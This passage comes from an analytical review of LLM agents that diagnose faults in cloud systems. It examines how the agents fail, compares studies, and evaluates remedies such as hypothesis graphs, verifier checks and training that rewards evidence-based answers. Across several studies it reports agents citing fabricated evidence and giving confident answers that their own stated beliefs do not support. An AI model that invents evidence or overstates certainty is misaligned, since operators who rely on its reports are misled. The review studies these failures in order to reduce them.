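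Fabricated evidence is not among the four, but it may still do harm, because the method is poor at detecting harm from failures in individual hypotheses. A trace counts as correct if any of its three hypotheses is right, and as containing fabricated evidence if any of them cites some, so a trace with a correct first diagnosis and invented evidence for the third counts as both. For the same reason, relying on insufficient evidence was associated with *more* correct diagnoses, which Riddell and colleagues regard as a side effect of requiring three hypotheses.

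Failure to update is associated with wrong diagnoses partly because it is defined as keeping a claim that the evidence contradicts. Evidence contradicts wrong diagnoses more often than right ones, so an agent with a correct diagnosis has fewer opportunities to make this error.

Lu and colleagues found an average of 3.29 failure modes in incorrect runs and 0.71 in correct ones. This gap doesn't show that one failure led to the next, because the counts don record the order in which failures occurred. One mistake can also receive several labels. An agent that settles on the wrong service will probably not check the right one's resources, test how the fault spread, or identify the failing unit, and each omission is a separate failure mode.

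Hard cases can produce the same pattern without any cascade. Suppose that half of all incidents are easy, with a 1% error rate per step, and half are hard, with a 5% rate, and that errors within an incident are independent. The average rate is 3%. An error is five times as likely to come from a hard incident as from an easy one, so the rate in the step after an error is

(5/6) × 5% + (1/6) × 1% ≈ 4.3%

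After a correct step, the chance of an error at the next step is just under 3%. In the pooled traces, errors would therefore tend to follow errors, even though no error had caused another. Real incidents vary across more than two levels of difficulty, and models and frameworks differ too, so pooled counts are compatible with self-conditioning but only weak evidence for it.

Such an association can depend heavily on circumstances. In Riddell and colleagues' results, treating an assumed tool result as real went with more correct diagnoses under ReAct, but with less than a quarter of the usual chance of a correct diagnosis under Plan-and-Execute. Under Plan-and-Execute, 69% of the traces with this failure also had an execution error, such as reaching the step limit, compared with 7% under ReAct. The difference may therefore be due more to execution errors than to the assumption itself.

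Execution errors could also explain the poor results of small models in more complex workflows, which Riddell and colleagues suggest are a sign of compounding. In the first test application, Llama 3.2 had the right component among its three hypotheses in 31% of single-pass runs, 23% of ReAct runs and 5% of Plan-and-Execute runs. Of the Plan-and-Execute runs, 77% ended in an execution error. If those runs count as wrong and the remaining 23% had done as well as the ReAct runs, the overall rate would have been about 5%. Errors may still have persisted in the broken runs, since a run may break down because the agent is stuck in a loop, but the low accuracy alone is no evidence that one wrong belief led to another.

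Song and colleagues tested models including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 on urban diagnosis and traced how failures developed. They found that gaps in the evidence persisted into later stages of the analysis. Agents that recovered did so by revising their assumptions and actions in response to feedback. Tracing the order of events is more informative than counting failures, but it doesn't show what would have happened without the gaps.

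Their scoring also gives an agent that names the wrong urban problem no credit for location or evidence, however good that part of its work is. One early error can therefore reduce the score to zero even if it doesn't affect any of the later steps.

### Longer runs and longer causal chains

If errors accumulate, longer runs should fail more often. In Lu and colleagues' results, incorrect runs took more rounds than correct ones, which seems to confirm this. The table covers frameworks that investigate one step at a time. A round contains at least one tool call, and depth is the number of links in the shortest path from the faulty service to the one that raised the alarm.

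| Framework and model | Accuracy | Rounds, correct runs | Rounds, incorrect runs | Accuracy at depth 2 | Accuracy at depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA agent, Qwen | 46.6% | 6.1 | 6.7 | 58.6% | 19.0% |
| TaskWeaver, Qwen | 65.2% | 13.2 | 14.5 | 79.6% | 33.3% |
| AIQ, Qwen | 77.6% | 50.0 | 55.1 | 86.8% | 42.9% |
| Claude Code, Qwen | 79.6% | 51.3 | 62.7 | 89.5% | 57.1% |
| ThinkDepth.ai, Qwen | 79.2% | 43.1 | 50.7 | 85.5% | 57.1% |
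| ThinkDepth.ai, Sonnet | 90.0% | 30.5 | 38.2 | 88.2% | 85.7% |

Comparing frameworks gives the opposite impression. With the same model, frameworks that ran for 40 rounds or more were far more accurate than those that stopped after six or fourteen. The frameworks differ in other ways too, but a long investigation can evidently still be accurate.

Within a framework, the difference in length is also too small to explain the failures. Sonnet was right in 90% of its runs, which averaged about 31 rounds. If its errors came from a constant risk per round, that risk would be about 0.34%, and a run of 38 rounds would still succeed 88% of the time, a drop of only about two percentage points. The agent more likely kept searching because it hadn't found the cause. Lu and colleagues similarly attribute the extra rounds to unproductive searching.

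Accuracy also fell with causal depth for nearly all the frameworks running on Qwen. When a fault is deeper, the agent must follow more links from the symptom back to the cause, and it can go wrong at each one. In ThinkDepth.ai, Qwen's accuracy at depth 2 would correspond to about 92% per link. At that rate it would be right about 68% of the time at depth 5, but measured accuracy was 57%.

That might suggest that later links are harder or that errors make further errors more likely, but the sample is too small to tell. The percentages at depth 5 all correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 21, so 57% is probably 12 incidents, and 68% would have been about 14.

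On the same incidents and in the same framework as Qwen, Sonnet's accuracy didn't fall steadily with depth. It was 88% at depth 2, 89% at depth 3, 97% at depth 4 and 86% at depth 5. A better model could largely overcome whatever made deep faults difficult for Qwen.

### Long tasks that newer models complete

The strongest evidence that errors don't inevitably compound is that models now complete very long tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. Its paper *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that public models complete tasks of up to 27 hours half of the time. In March 2025, that length was about an hour.

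If the risk were constant, a model with a 50% success rate on 27-hour tasks would have a 2.5% chance of failure for each hour of human work. A model that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks has a 50% chance of failure per hour. Even if errors still accumulate, they now ruin tasks at a far lower rate. We can't tell from these figures how much of the drop comes from making fewer errors and how much from catching more of them.

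Sinha and colleagues found a similar range among models from 2025. They measured how many additions a thinking model could carry out in a single turn and still give the right total at least 80% of the time. The limit was 2,176 additions for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the constant-rate model, these limits imply roughly one uncorrected error in 10,000 additions for GPT-5 and one in 540 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

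METR's result applies only partly to diagnosis, and even in METR's tests the model fails 27-hour tasks half of the time. The tasks are largely software work, and the longest ones have answers that can be checked. Running a program often shows whether it works, which exposes errors that would otherwise persist. The agent in the checkout incident gets a comparable check in turn 7, when the orders speed up after the operator redirects the invoices. A medical agent may have to commit to a diagnosis before anyone knows whether the treatment works.

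### Right answers reached by unsound reasoning

Errors along the way don't always lead to a wrong diagnosis, so a correct one is no proof that the reasoning behind it was sound. Lu and colleagues asked each agent to list the links through which the fault had spread, and compared the list with the true one using

F1 = 2 × correct links / (links reported + true links)

If a fault spread along three links and an agent reports three, two of them correct, it scores 4/6, or about 0.67. No framework averaged higher than that, even in runs that named the right service. Replacing Qwen with Sonnet in ThinkDepth.ai raised accuracy in finding the cause by 10.8 percentage points, but the score for tracing how the fault spread rose only from 0.66 to 0.67 in correct runs.

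An agent can score low without having guessed. The true list includes every path from the cause to the symptom, and an agent may reasonably stop once it has followed one of them. The agent also wrote its list at the end of the run, so the list may not match what it had checked.

*OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that labels the steps by which a fault spreads. According to Lu and colleagues, it reports that 76.0% of agents identified a correct root-cause service, but only 61.5% followed a verified path to it. If every agent that followed such a path also named the right service, about one in five of the correct answers lacked a verified path.

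An agent can get the right answer in this way because it has a limited number of services to choose from, and the faulty one often looks abnormal. In the checkout incident, it might correctly blame node 4's disk but wrongly claim that the delay reached the checkout through the database. Replacing the disk would solve the problem, and a benchmark that scores only the cause would give the agent full marks. But an operator who relied on the rest of the report might spend hours looking for damage in a database that had worked normally.

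## Remedies that have been tested

A remedy that raises accuracy may not have reduced the failure it was meant to prevent, because an agent can reach a correct diagnosis by unsound reasoning. Researchers have tried changing the record an agent keeps, its instructions, the messages and checks around it, and the model's training. Several of these changes improved diagnosis, probably mostly because the agents searched further before answering. Agents' misreading of evidence has been much harder to reduce.

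### Graph of States

Luo and colleagues built Graph of States, a framework that keeps an explicit record of the investigation as a graph of symptoms, evidence and hypotheses. Its links show which symptom suggested a hypothesis, which hypotheses are more specific versions of others, and which evidence supports or refutes each hypothesis. Every hypothesis has a confidence score and a level. For example, "storage is at fault" might be at level 1, and "a disk on node 4 is failing" at level 2.

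A central agent directs several specialists, which call the tools. Each round has five steps.

1. The framework selects the hypothesis with the highest score at the current level as the focus.
2. The central agent plans how to investigate the focus, and the specialists gather the evidence.
3. The central agent adds the findings to the graph and adjusts the scores.
4. The framework checks whether every broader hypothesis behind the focus still leads at its own level. If one has lost its lead, the framework returns to that level and deletes all hypotheses at deeper levels, since they rested on the demoted one.
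5. The framework decides whether to go deeper, using two thresholds.

The leading hypothesis h₁ must be far enough ahead of the runner-up h₂, and it must have enough supporting findings:

P(h₁) − P(h₂) > δ and supporting findings for h₁ ≥ η

If a hypothesis meets both conditions and is specific enough to act on, the central agent reports it. If it meets them but is too broad, the agent splits it into more specific hypotheses at the next level. If it fails either condition, the agent gathers more evidence at the same level.

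The table applies these rules to the checkout incident, with invented scores, δ = 0.2 and η = 2.

| Round | New evidence | Release | Storage | Database | What the rules do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Checkout slow since 14:05 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 | Focus on the release |
| 1 | The release came 15 minutes earlier; nearly all the delay is in saving the invoice | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | Go deeper, to "the release changed how invoices are saved" |
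| 2 | Slow saves come from old and new servers, all on node 4 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | Delete the deeper hypotheses about the release, then go deeper under storage |
| 3 | Node 4's log shows retries on one disk; its metrics show that only this disk is slow | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | Report the failing disk |

In round 2, the agent can't keep pursuing the hypothesis that the release changed the invoices, because the framework has deleted it. The evidence remains in the graph, so the agent doesn't have to repeat the request traces.

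The example also shows two weaknesses. In round 1, the thresholds let the agent go deeper into the wrong hypothesis. Two findings supported the release as the cause, but a failing disk would also have delayed the invoices, and the second threshold counts a finding in full even when another cause could explain it. In round 2, the deletion depends on the central agent, a language model, lowering the release's score. If it had recorded the slow saves on old servers as irrelevant, or found a way to reconcile them with the release hypothesis, the rule would not have applied.

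### Results for Graph of States

With GPT-5.1, Graph of States gave more exact diagnoses than any of the eight other agents. The table shows the automatic grades. "Best other agent" means the best on each measure, so it isn't always the same agent.

| | Incidents, exact | Incidents, at least relevant | Medical, exact | Medical, at least relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph of States | 70.67% | 88.00% | 31.88% | 74.64% |
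| Best other agent | 34.00% | 86.67% | 23.19% | 63.04% |
| Plain single agent | 26.67% | 81.33% | 21.01% | 47.83% |

On the Lenovo incidents, Graph of States and the other agents gave similar shares of relevant answers, but Graph of States more often got from the right area to the exact cause. Its main contribution there was therefore probably to prevent early stopping. Luo and colleagues found early stopping in 19% of its failures, compared with 64% for the other agents. Context drift fell from 41% to 10% and failed backtracking from 53% to 31%. These figures are rough because the denominators are uncertain.

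Part of the gain on the incidents may come from how the teams divided the work. Graph of States had specialists for Linux, networks and databases. The competing teams had specialists for resources such as processors, memory and disks, each limited to data about its own resource. A fault that involves several resources would be harder for them to trace, whatever record they kept.

The medical comparison is fairer in this respect, because all the teams had the same roles. Its gain was smaller, with 44 exact diagnoses out of 138 compared with 32. The automatic judge was also unreliable. It gave inconsistent scores to four of ten sample cases when the researchers ran it five times. A clinical researcher who graded the answers by hand found a larger difference, 39.86% compared with 26.09%, which makes it more likely that the improvement is real.

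The researchers then removed parts of the framework and repeated the medical test. The "state machine" is the part that moves the investigation between levels.

| Version | Exact diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Complete framework | 31.88% |
| Without the focus | 19.57% |
| Structured text in place of the graph | 18.12% |
| Without the graph | 12.32% |
| Without the state machine | 12.32% |
| Plain single agent, for comparison | 21.01% |

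Every reduced version did worse than the plain single agent, which has neither the graph nor the state machine. Removing a part seems to have broken a system designed around it, so the difference between 31.88% and 12.32% greatly overstates what the graph adds to a working agent. Luo and colleagues nevertheless take the drop to 12.32% as evidence that both parts are indispensable. They could have measured the graph's contribution by adding it to the plain agent and leaving everything else the same.

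Moderate thresholds prevented hasty diagnoses, but very high ones made the system stop at a broad answer because it never had enough evidence to give a more specific one.

Graph of States did less well in an independent test by Lu and colleagues. With Qwen 3.5 Plus, it named the right service in 48.2% of their 500 incidents. ThinkDepth.ai, a general research agent that keeps no dedicated record of hypotheses, reached 79.2% with the same model. Lu and colleagues blame the design of Graph of States, which fixes the hypotheses at the start and, with only three retrieval steps, tests just the most credible one.

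ThinkDepth.ai also used about 19 times as many tokens. Graph of States did well among the frameworks that used fewer tokens, slightly outperforming the OpenRCA agent with a quarter as many. So an explicit record may help an agent use a limited number of tokens well, but it doesn't make up for ending the search too soon.

### Changing the instructions

Kim and colleagues tried two prompts on Claude Sonnet 4, using 70 incidents from a bank. One required the agent to state a hypothesis for each category of metric, so that it couldn't ignore memory or the network. The other described common mistakes and instructed the agent to avoid them.

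The first prompt did widen the search, but neither prompt noticeably reduced misreading or produced a meaningful improvement in diagnosis.

The result for misreading is more informative than the result for accuracy, because misreading was common enough for a large reduction to show. Sonnet 4 had originally diagnosed only 4.4% of the bank incidents completely, or about three in 70, so even doubling its accuracy would have added only about three correct diagnoses.

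Jhaveri and colleagues had more success with two prompts for the number game, both adapted from studies of people. "Think-in-Opposites" instructs the model to pick a property of its last test and propose a triple with the opposite one. In the earlier example, a model whose guess is "all prime" and whose last test was 23, 19, 13 might pick the property "odd" and try 8, 6, 4, which refutes the guess.

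In "Dual-Goal", the model has to find two rules, DAX and MED, where MED covers every triple that DAX excludes. The feedback on each triple is "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no". A triple that doesn't fit one rule is therefore a positive example of the other, which gives the model a reason to look for both.

The reported improvement from 42% to 56% is an average over both prompts for the six models with thinking mode. The results for the other five were mixed.

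| Average success rate | Thinking mode | No thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 42% | 19% |
| Think-in-Opposites | 55% | 25% |
| Dual-Goal | 57% | 13% |

Qwen3-32B in non-thinking mode fell from 33% to 10% under Dual-Goal. Following two complementary rules may be too demanding for a model that has to answer without reasoning first.

In diagnosis, Think-in-Opposites would lead an agent that had just searched the updated servers for slow saves to search the old ones next, which is the deciding test in the checkout incident. But a diagnostic query has many properties that could be reversed. The agent could search this morning instead of this afternoon, or any other part of the shop instead of checkout. It still has to know which property separates its hypotheses. Jhaveri and colleagues didn't test the prompts on diagnosis.

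### Fuller messages

When Kim and colleagues introduced fuller messages between the two halves of the OpenRCA agent, communication errors fell and correct diagnoses rose, though from a very low base. Among 41 bank incidents, GPT-5 mini went from no correct diagnoses to two, Gemini 2.5 Pro from one to three and Solar Pro 2 from two to three. Across the three models, the total rose from three to eight correct diagnoses in 123 attempts.

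The change is still worth making, since the runs took 22% less time and used slightly fewer tokens in total. But most failures evidently had other causes. Clear messages between the agents don't help much if one of them misunderstands the data.

They also fixed a purely technical fault in which the agent sometimes loaded the same data repeatedly until the computer ran out of memory and the investigation crashed. A monitor now stops the code before that happens and prompts the agent to write a version that needs less memory, which eliminated the crashes.

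### Checks before and after the investigation

Lu and colleagues used their list of failures to build DiagGuard, a set of prompts and tools that can be added to an existing framework. It has two parts, neither of which is given the correct diagnosis. The "Grounder" gives the agent an overview of the available data before the first query. The "Verifier" warns the agent at the start about common omissions and misreadings, then requires it to reconcile its draft answer with the evidence it has collected.

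In the checkout incident, the Grounder could show that disk metrics exist for each storage node. The Verifier could require an agent that blames the release to explain the slow saves from the old servers. In the similar test incident where the unaided agent blamed a noisy advertising service, the agent with DiagGuard went on to examine the storage and found the faulty disk.

DiagGuard improved accuracy in all 14 tested combinations of framework, model and benchmark, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. The researchers derived its rules from a different set of incidents, so the gains don't come from tailoring the rules to the test cases.

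The gain depended heavily on the framework. Twelve of the combinations each used only 57 incidents, so 3.5 points is two incidents and 35.1 points is 20. The multi-agent framework mABC gained the most, having originally solved only two of the 57 with the model Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro. ThinkDepth.ai gained 3.5 points with Qwen and 7.0 with Doubao. Graph of States gained 10.5 and 15.8 respectively, which suggests that its own record of hypotheses had not prevented many of these failures.

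A larger test separated the two parts of DiagGuard. The researchers ran ThinkDepth.ai with Doubao five times on each of 400 incidents.

| Version | Correct diagnoses | Tokens per incident |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 43.5% | 177,000 |
| Verifier only | 47.6% | 344,000 |
| Grounder only | 48.0% | 212,000 |
| Both | 52.5% | 319,000 |

This ablation is much more informative than the one for Graph of States, because it starts from a working agent and each part improves it. The two separate gains add up almost exactly to the combined gain. Extra computation alone probably does not explain the gains, since the Verifier used the most tokens and helped the least. A comparison with an agent that spent the same number of tokens without any checks would still have been useful.

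On the 57 incidents, the average number of failure types per run fell from 1.94 to 1.39. Agents more often tested whether a fault had passed from one service to the next. As with Kim and colleagues' prompts, however, misreading of telemetry did not fall significantly. The Verifier has the agent compare its answer with the evidence, but an agent that has misread the evidence will still find that its answer matches.

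Other frameworks change the information the model starts with. *EviRCA* (2026) uses ordinary code to detect anomalies and extract the evidence, and leaves only the final reasoning to the language model. This should prevent errors such as searching the wrong hours. But it can't be a complete remedy, because Riddell and colleagues also gave their models a prepared list of alerts and still found fabricated evidence in 44% of the ReAct traces.

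*From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026) describes OpsHarness, which learns good practice for a particular system from earlier successful and failed diagnoses. It named the right cause first in 59.0% of cases, a relative gain of 63.4% over a general agent without it, which implies about 36% for the general agent. Familiarity with a system may give agents some of the knowledge they otherwise lack when interpreting its data.

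### Hypothesis records

In Takahara and Mizoguchi's Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, the agent keeps a register of hypotheses. It gives each one a probability and can change that probability only by attaching evidence. It must also certify that a calculation or analysis is sound before the probability can change. The software accepts the verdict "supported" only at 80% or above and "refuted" only at 20% or below. A hypothesis that the agent can't test further becomes "dormant", with a stated reason.

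Every change stays in the log, so in the checkout incident the database entry would keep both the verdict and the measurement behind it.

The planning agent without the register recorded no explicit changes of belief, while the agent with it regularly moved from evidence to a change of belief. This difference partly follows from the design, because only one of the agents had a tool for recording beliefs. Each agent had three runs, and the study doesn't compare the accuracy of their conclusions.

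Keeping the register properly also takes a capable model. GPT-5.5 gave every hypothesis a final status, but GPT-5.4-mini left 36% of them open on average. In one run, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and performed calculations, but never linked the results to any hypothesis. The agent also estimates its own probabilities and judges its own evidence, so a complete and orderly register can still contain misread evidence.

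Graph of States deletes hypotheses that depended on a refuted one, whereas *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (2026) removes refuted beliefs from the active list but keeps them in a permanent history. Keeping them seems better for a long diagnosis, because an agent with no record of a deleted hypothesis may propose it again. *EvoBelief* (2026) can also narrow a rule when later evidence contradicts part of it. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) evaluates each new hypothesis against all the evidence so far, which matters when the agent proposes the right explanation late.

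There is better evidence for a similar approach, Zhao and colleagues' framework of competing causal models, in which a revised model must also fit the earlier experiments. First-attempt success rose from 2% to 38% with GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 also showed a large gain. The researchers also tried methods that improve an agent's prompts or give it memories of earlier reasoning, but none exceeded 11% with either model. Revising an explicit model of the world therefore seems to have helped more than general learning from experience, at least for these invented physical laws.

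### Investigators that challenge their own diagnosis

*LLM-as-an-Investigator* tests a system for diagnosing household and workshop faults, such as a water pump that sometimes fails to start. One part of the system interviews the user and proposes a diagnosis. A second part keeps a list of competing causes and makes its own diagnosis from the same answers. If the two disagree, a third part looks for a question that would distinguish between their diagnoses. For the pump, one part might diagnose a faulty pressure switch and the other a faulty starting capacitor. The system could then ask whether the motor hums when it fails to start, because a hum would show that power is reaching it.

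Even when the two parts agree, the system looks for a rival cause that it hasn't yet challenged. It keeps the first diagnosis unless a cited observation favours the rival and passes a separate check. The user's theory doesn't count as an observation.

The test used 100 solved problems from technical forums, with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the investigator and a simulated user who didn't know the solution. A grader scored each diagnosis out of 100, with partial credit for naming the right area. The system averaged 79.2 points, compared with 72.8 for a simpler agent that also reasoned and asked questions. The confidence intervals overlap, but the advantage was similar with GPT-5.6 Terra (75.4 against 69.2) and Claude Sonnet 5 (76.1 against 68.4).

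The number of questions doesn't explain the gain, because the system asked 5.2 on average and an agent that always asked five scored 72.3. Removing the list of competing causes and the investigation built on it lowered the score to 72.8, and removing the attempts to refute the leading cause lowered it to 74.0. These reduced versions did about as well as the simpler agents, so this ablation's estimates of what each part adds are more believable than those from the Graph of States ablation.

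Removing the numerical updates to the hypotheses' weights lowered the score by only 0.7 points. One reason may be that the system is designed to limit these updates, so a single answer can change the odds between two causes by at most a factor of two. In the earlier calculation for the checkout incident, finding slow saves on the old servers changed the odds between the release and the disk from 4:1 to 4:19. Under this limit, the odds would fall only to 2:1, and the release would still be the more likely cause. The limit protects the system from misleading answers but also weakens decisive ones, though the final choice doesn't depend on the weights alone.

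Choosing among the hypotheses remained a problem. If the system had always picked the best cause on its list, it would have scored 89.2. An agent using a branching search listed 21 causes on average, more than twice as many. It would have scored 84.0 with the best choices, but its actual choices scored 61.5. Listing more causes doesn't help much if an agent can't tell which one the evidence supports. Sometimes, though, the available answers may not have been enough to identify the cause.

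The system was also somewhat vulnerable to suggestion. When the simulated user added a plausible but wrong theory to ten of the problems, the average score fell from 80 to 76, and the system adopted the wrong theory in two cases. The other agents weren't tested this way, so the result doesn't show whether this design resists wrong suggestions better than a simpler one.

### Training

Training could teach a model good habits so that it no longer needs special instructions. Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on tests that a model had proposed under the Think-in-Opposites prompt, but gave the models being trained only the plain instructions. The trained models did about as well as models that received the prompt. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on the prompted outputs of a 32-billion-parameter model nearly tripled the smaller model's success rate.

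Some of the benefit carried over to finding which objects switch on a machine, though the prompt itself helped more there. The smaller model also improved at correcting its mathematics. With up to five retries after a wrong answer, it solved 60% of problems from a difficult competition, up from 33% before the training. The larger model's gain, from 73% to 80%, could be due to chance.

In the mathematics test, the researchers told the model each time that its answer was wrong. A diagnostic agent has to recognise its mistakes from the evidence, so the result mainly shows that the trained model was better at finding another approach after being told it was wrong.

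Training that rewards only the final answer can encourage guessing, because a lucky guess earns as much as a well-supported diagnosis. Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, reward each action according to the evidence available at the time. They train agents in a simulator that knows how every possible answer would affect what the agent sees. It can therefore calculate the exact probability of each answer θ after the observations o₁ to oₜ:

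P(θ | o₁, …, oₜ) ∝ P(θ) × P(o₁ | θ) × … × P(oₜ | θ)

(The full version also takes into account the actions that produced the observations.)

In one task, a red cylinder is under one of four cups. The agent has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding it, so cups 2 and 4 are equally likely. Lifting another cup gets a reward of about 0, while answering "cup 4" gets about −7, even if the cylinder is there. By the same principle, an agent in the checkout incident would be penalised for blaming the release after turn 4, because the disk is still a possible cause.

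The method improved all three vision-language models on all three benchmarks, by 17.1% on average. It also reduced the share of answers given before the evidence was sufficient, from 76–87% to 44–46%. Training on the final answer alone made the models worse on average.

Before training, the models picked one answer at 3% to 68% of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and they still stated that several answers were possible. After training, they did so at 0.1% to 2.2% of such turns. Sin and colleagues also found that a simple rule rejecting the agent's first answer didn't solve the problem, because the software couldn't determine whether the observations were sufficient.

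The trained agents did better because they kept investigating while the answer was open, not because they interpreted evidence better. Given the same amount of evidence, their answers were no more accurate than before, and their next steps were no more informative. Their stated beliefs were not consistently more exact either. The training is therefore a good remedy for premature closure, but it does little about misread evidence or poorly chosen tests.

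The method would also be hard to apply to real incidents. The simulated tasks have a known set of answers, and each action has a predictable result. For a cloud system, somebody would have to list every plausible fault and specify how likely each log entry or metric would be under it. *DataTrace* (2026) takes a less demanding approach for faults in data pipelines. It uses the recorded origin of each piece of data to work out the correct chain of reasoning, then scores how much of that chain the agent covered. A training signal of this kind can distinguish a supported diagnosis from a lucky guess without calculating the probability of every possible cause.

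## Whether the model or the framework is responsible

Researchers disagree about whether the model or the framework causes these failures. Developers need to know which, because training changes the model, while hypothesis records and checks change the framework.

Luo and colleagues blame the structure of existing frameworks. They argue that agents fabricate evidence and lose track because hypotheses and facts exist only as unstructured text in the context, and that agents stop too early or fail to backtrack because the framework leaves those decisions entirely to the model. Kim and colleagues blame the architecture that their five models shared. Ríos-García and colleagues blame the model. They report that reasoning ability accounts for 41.4% of the explained variance in success and the framework for 1.5%, and conclude that better frameworks alone can't fix the failures.

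### What each study kept constant

A comparison can only show the effect of something that varies. If every server in the checkout incident had run the new release, the comparison in turn 5 could not have ruled the release out.

Luo and colleagues varied the framework but ran every agent on GPT-5.1. Their results suggest that a framework can change how often this model fails, but don't show how another model would have done in the original frameworks. ThinkDepth.ai keeps no dedicated record of hypotheses either, and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 it still named the right service in 90% of Lu and colleagues' incidents. Unstructured context may make diagnosis harder, but evidently a good model can often succeed despite it.

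Kim and colleagues ran five models in the same framework. All five often misread data (67% to 80% of runs) and explored too little (54% to 74%). The researchers infer that "the shared framework" is the main bottleneck, since the models come from different providers and differ in ability. But a weakness common to all five models would produce the same pattern, and so would the difficulty of the incidents, which come with more than 523 million lines of telemetry. Riddell and colleagues found that agents misread metrics about equally often in two different workflows, which fits a common weakness in the models somewhat better than a flaw in the framework.

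Kim and colleagues also call the misreading "a structural property of the generation process", which sounds like a property of the model. They may mean that a framework has to catch the error whatever its cause. That would be a reasonable position on the remedy, but it wouldn't establish what causes the error.

Some failures probably occur only when a weak model is combined with an unhelpful framework. The OpenRCA agent's pointless repetitions, for example, were common with GPT-5 mini and absent with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

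### What "explained variance" means

Ríos-García and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts an agent's probability of success, p. In simplified form it is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = baseline + knowledge + reasoning + framework + tool descriptions + task

The left side is the log-odds of success, which is 0 when p is 50% and about 1.1 when p is 75%. The researchers compared how much each term on the right varies across the tested combinations. The reasoning term accounts for 41.4% of the variation in the prediction, which does not mean that poor reasoning caused 41.4% of the failures.

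These shares depend on which models and frameworks the researchers chose. Suppose three models contribute −1, 0 and 1 to the log-odds, a variance of 0.67, and two similar frameworks contribute −0.2 and 0.2, a variance of 0.04. The framework's share is then 0.04 / 0.71, or about 6%. With the same models but two very different frameworks that contributed −1 and 1, the framework's share would be 60%.

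The two frameworks in the study were similar. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool calls as one stream of text, while the other uses the built-in tool-call format of the model's interface, but both add each result to a flat history. Luo and colleagues blame this kind of history, so the 1.5% figure doesn't test their claim. If a flat history harmed every run equally, it would explain none of the variance, even if it ruined many diagnoses. The paper acknowledges that more elaborate frameworks were outside its scope.

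The statistical model also assumes that switching frameworks has the same effect on every model. The researchers compared eight versions of it, and none allows the effect to differ between models. The scores in the paper's appendix suggest that it does. Averaged over the 17 task settings, with equal weight for each, they are:

| Model | ReAct | Built-in tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 49% |
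| GPT-4o | 22% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4% | 32% |

Without ReAct, two models scored a few points lower and the third, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 28 points higher. On one task, building a surface for a catalysis study, its score rose from 0% to 100%. ReAct's format probably caused much of its trouble, since 41% of its traces contained malformed responses, such as missing closing tags.

The reasoning term may have absorbed some of that trouble. The researchers estimated each model's knowledge and reasoning from separate test questions, then let the effects of both vary by task setting. With only three models, such flexible terms can fit almost any difference between the models, whatever its source. The model seems to matter more than the choice between these two frameworks, but the comparison doesn't support the broader conclusion that work on frameworks can't fix the failures.

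### Nine frameworks and two models

Lu and colleagues varied both the model and the framework, though not in every combination. Replacing Qwen 3.5 Plus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in ThinkDepth.ai raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points, while the three best frameworks on Qwen differed by only 2.0 points. They therefore call the model "the dominant lever", but only among the best frameworks.

That restriction matters a great deal, because accuracy on Qwen ranged from 42.6% to 79.6% across all nine frameworks. The best three have similar scores partly because Lu and colleagues grouped them by their results. They also have similar designs. All three let the model keep querying the telemetry as evidence comes in, while the weaker frameworks restrict this in some way. TaskWeaver (65.2%) follows a fixed plan, RCLAgent V2 (53.4%) checks each step of a request trace in isolation, and OpsAgent (45.8%)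 makes no telemetry queries.

The figures of 37 and 10.8 do not show that the framework matters more than three times as much as the model. A range over nine frameworks tends to be wider than a range over two models, and a weaker second model would have widened the gap between models. mABC, the weakest of the nine frameworks, solved 20 of 57 incidents on another benchmark with Qwen and two with Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, a difference of 32 percentage points from changing the model.

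### How often agents fail and in which way

The two sides may be partly answering different questions. Ríos-García and colleagues mainly explain how often agents succeed, while Luo and colleagues and Kim and colleagues mainly explain why particular failures recur. A better model could fail less often but still in the same ways.

Lu and colleagues tested something close to this on the 57 incidents, with six frameworks and two models, Qwen and Doubao. For each combination they listed the share of incorrect runs that contained each of eleven failure modes. They then compared these profiles using cosine similarity:

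similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

A profile of 60% anchor lock and 30% misread semantics has a similarity of 1 with a profile of 30% and 15%, because the ratio between the two failures is the same. The measure therefore reflects the mix of failures but not how common they are overall.

Profiles from the same framework with different models had an average similarity of 0.950, while profiles from different frameworks averaged 0.767. With DiagGuard's checks added, the averages were 0.897 and 0.720. The framework clearly affects the mix, but every pair in the 0.767 average compares one framework on Qwen with another on Doubao, so the model differs too. Comparing different frameworks on the same model would better isolate the framework's effect.

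Qwen and Doubao may also be unusually alike. The same calculation for Qwen and Sonnet in ThinkDepth.ai, using the main study's failure rates, gives 0.91 for the same eleven modes. Including schema-out claims, which were far more common with Sonnet, lowers the figure to 0.84. Both figures are still above 0.767, although they come from a different benchmark.

However, what an agent looks up may depend more on the model than on the framework, at least when the framework leaves the choice to the model. Four general-purpose frameworks running on Qwen had very similar mixes of query purposes (similarity 0.947 to 0.989). Sonnet's mix in one of these frameworks was less similar to all four (0.907 to 0.928), including Qwen's mix in the same framework.

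Ríos-García and colleagues' own data include a small comparison of the two frameworks on fabricated evidence. Their 68% and 26% figures cover only ReAct, but two experts also labelled 773 traces from both frameworks by hand. GPT-4o asserted fabricated or unjustified content 139 times under ReAct and 28 times with built-in tool calls. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the counts were 53 and 48. These are totals, so some of the difference could come from the number or length of the traces. Even so, GPT-4o's fivefold difference is hard to reconcile with the view that the framework hardly affects behaviour.

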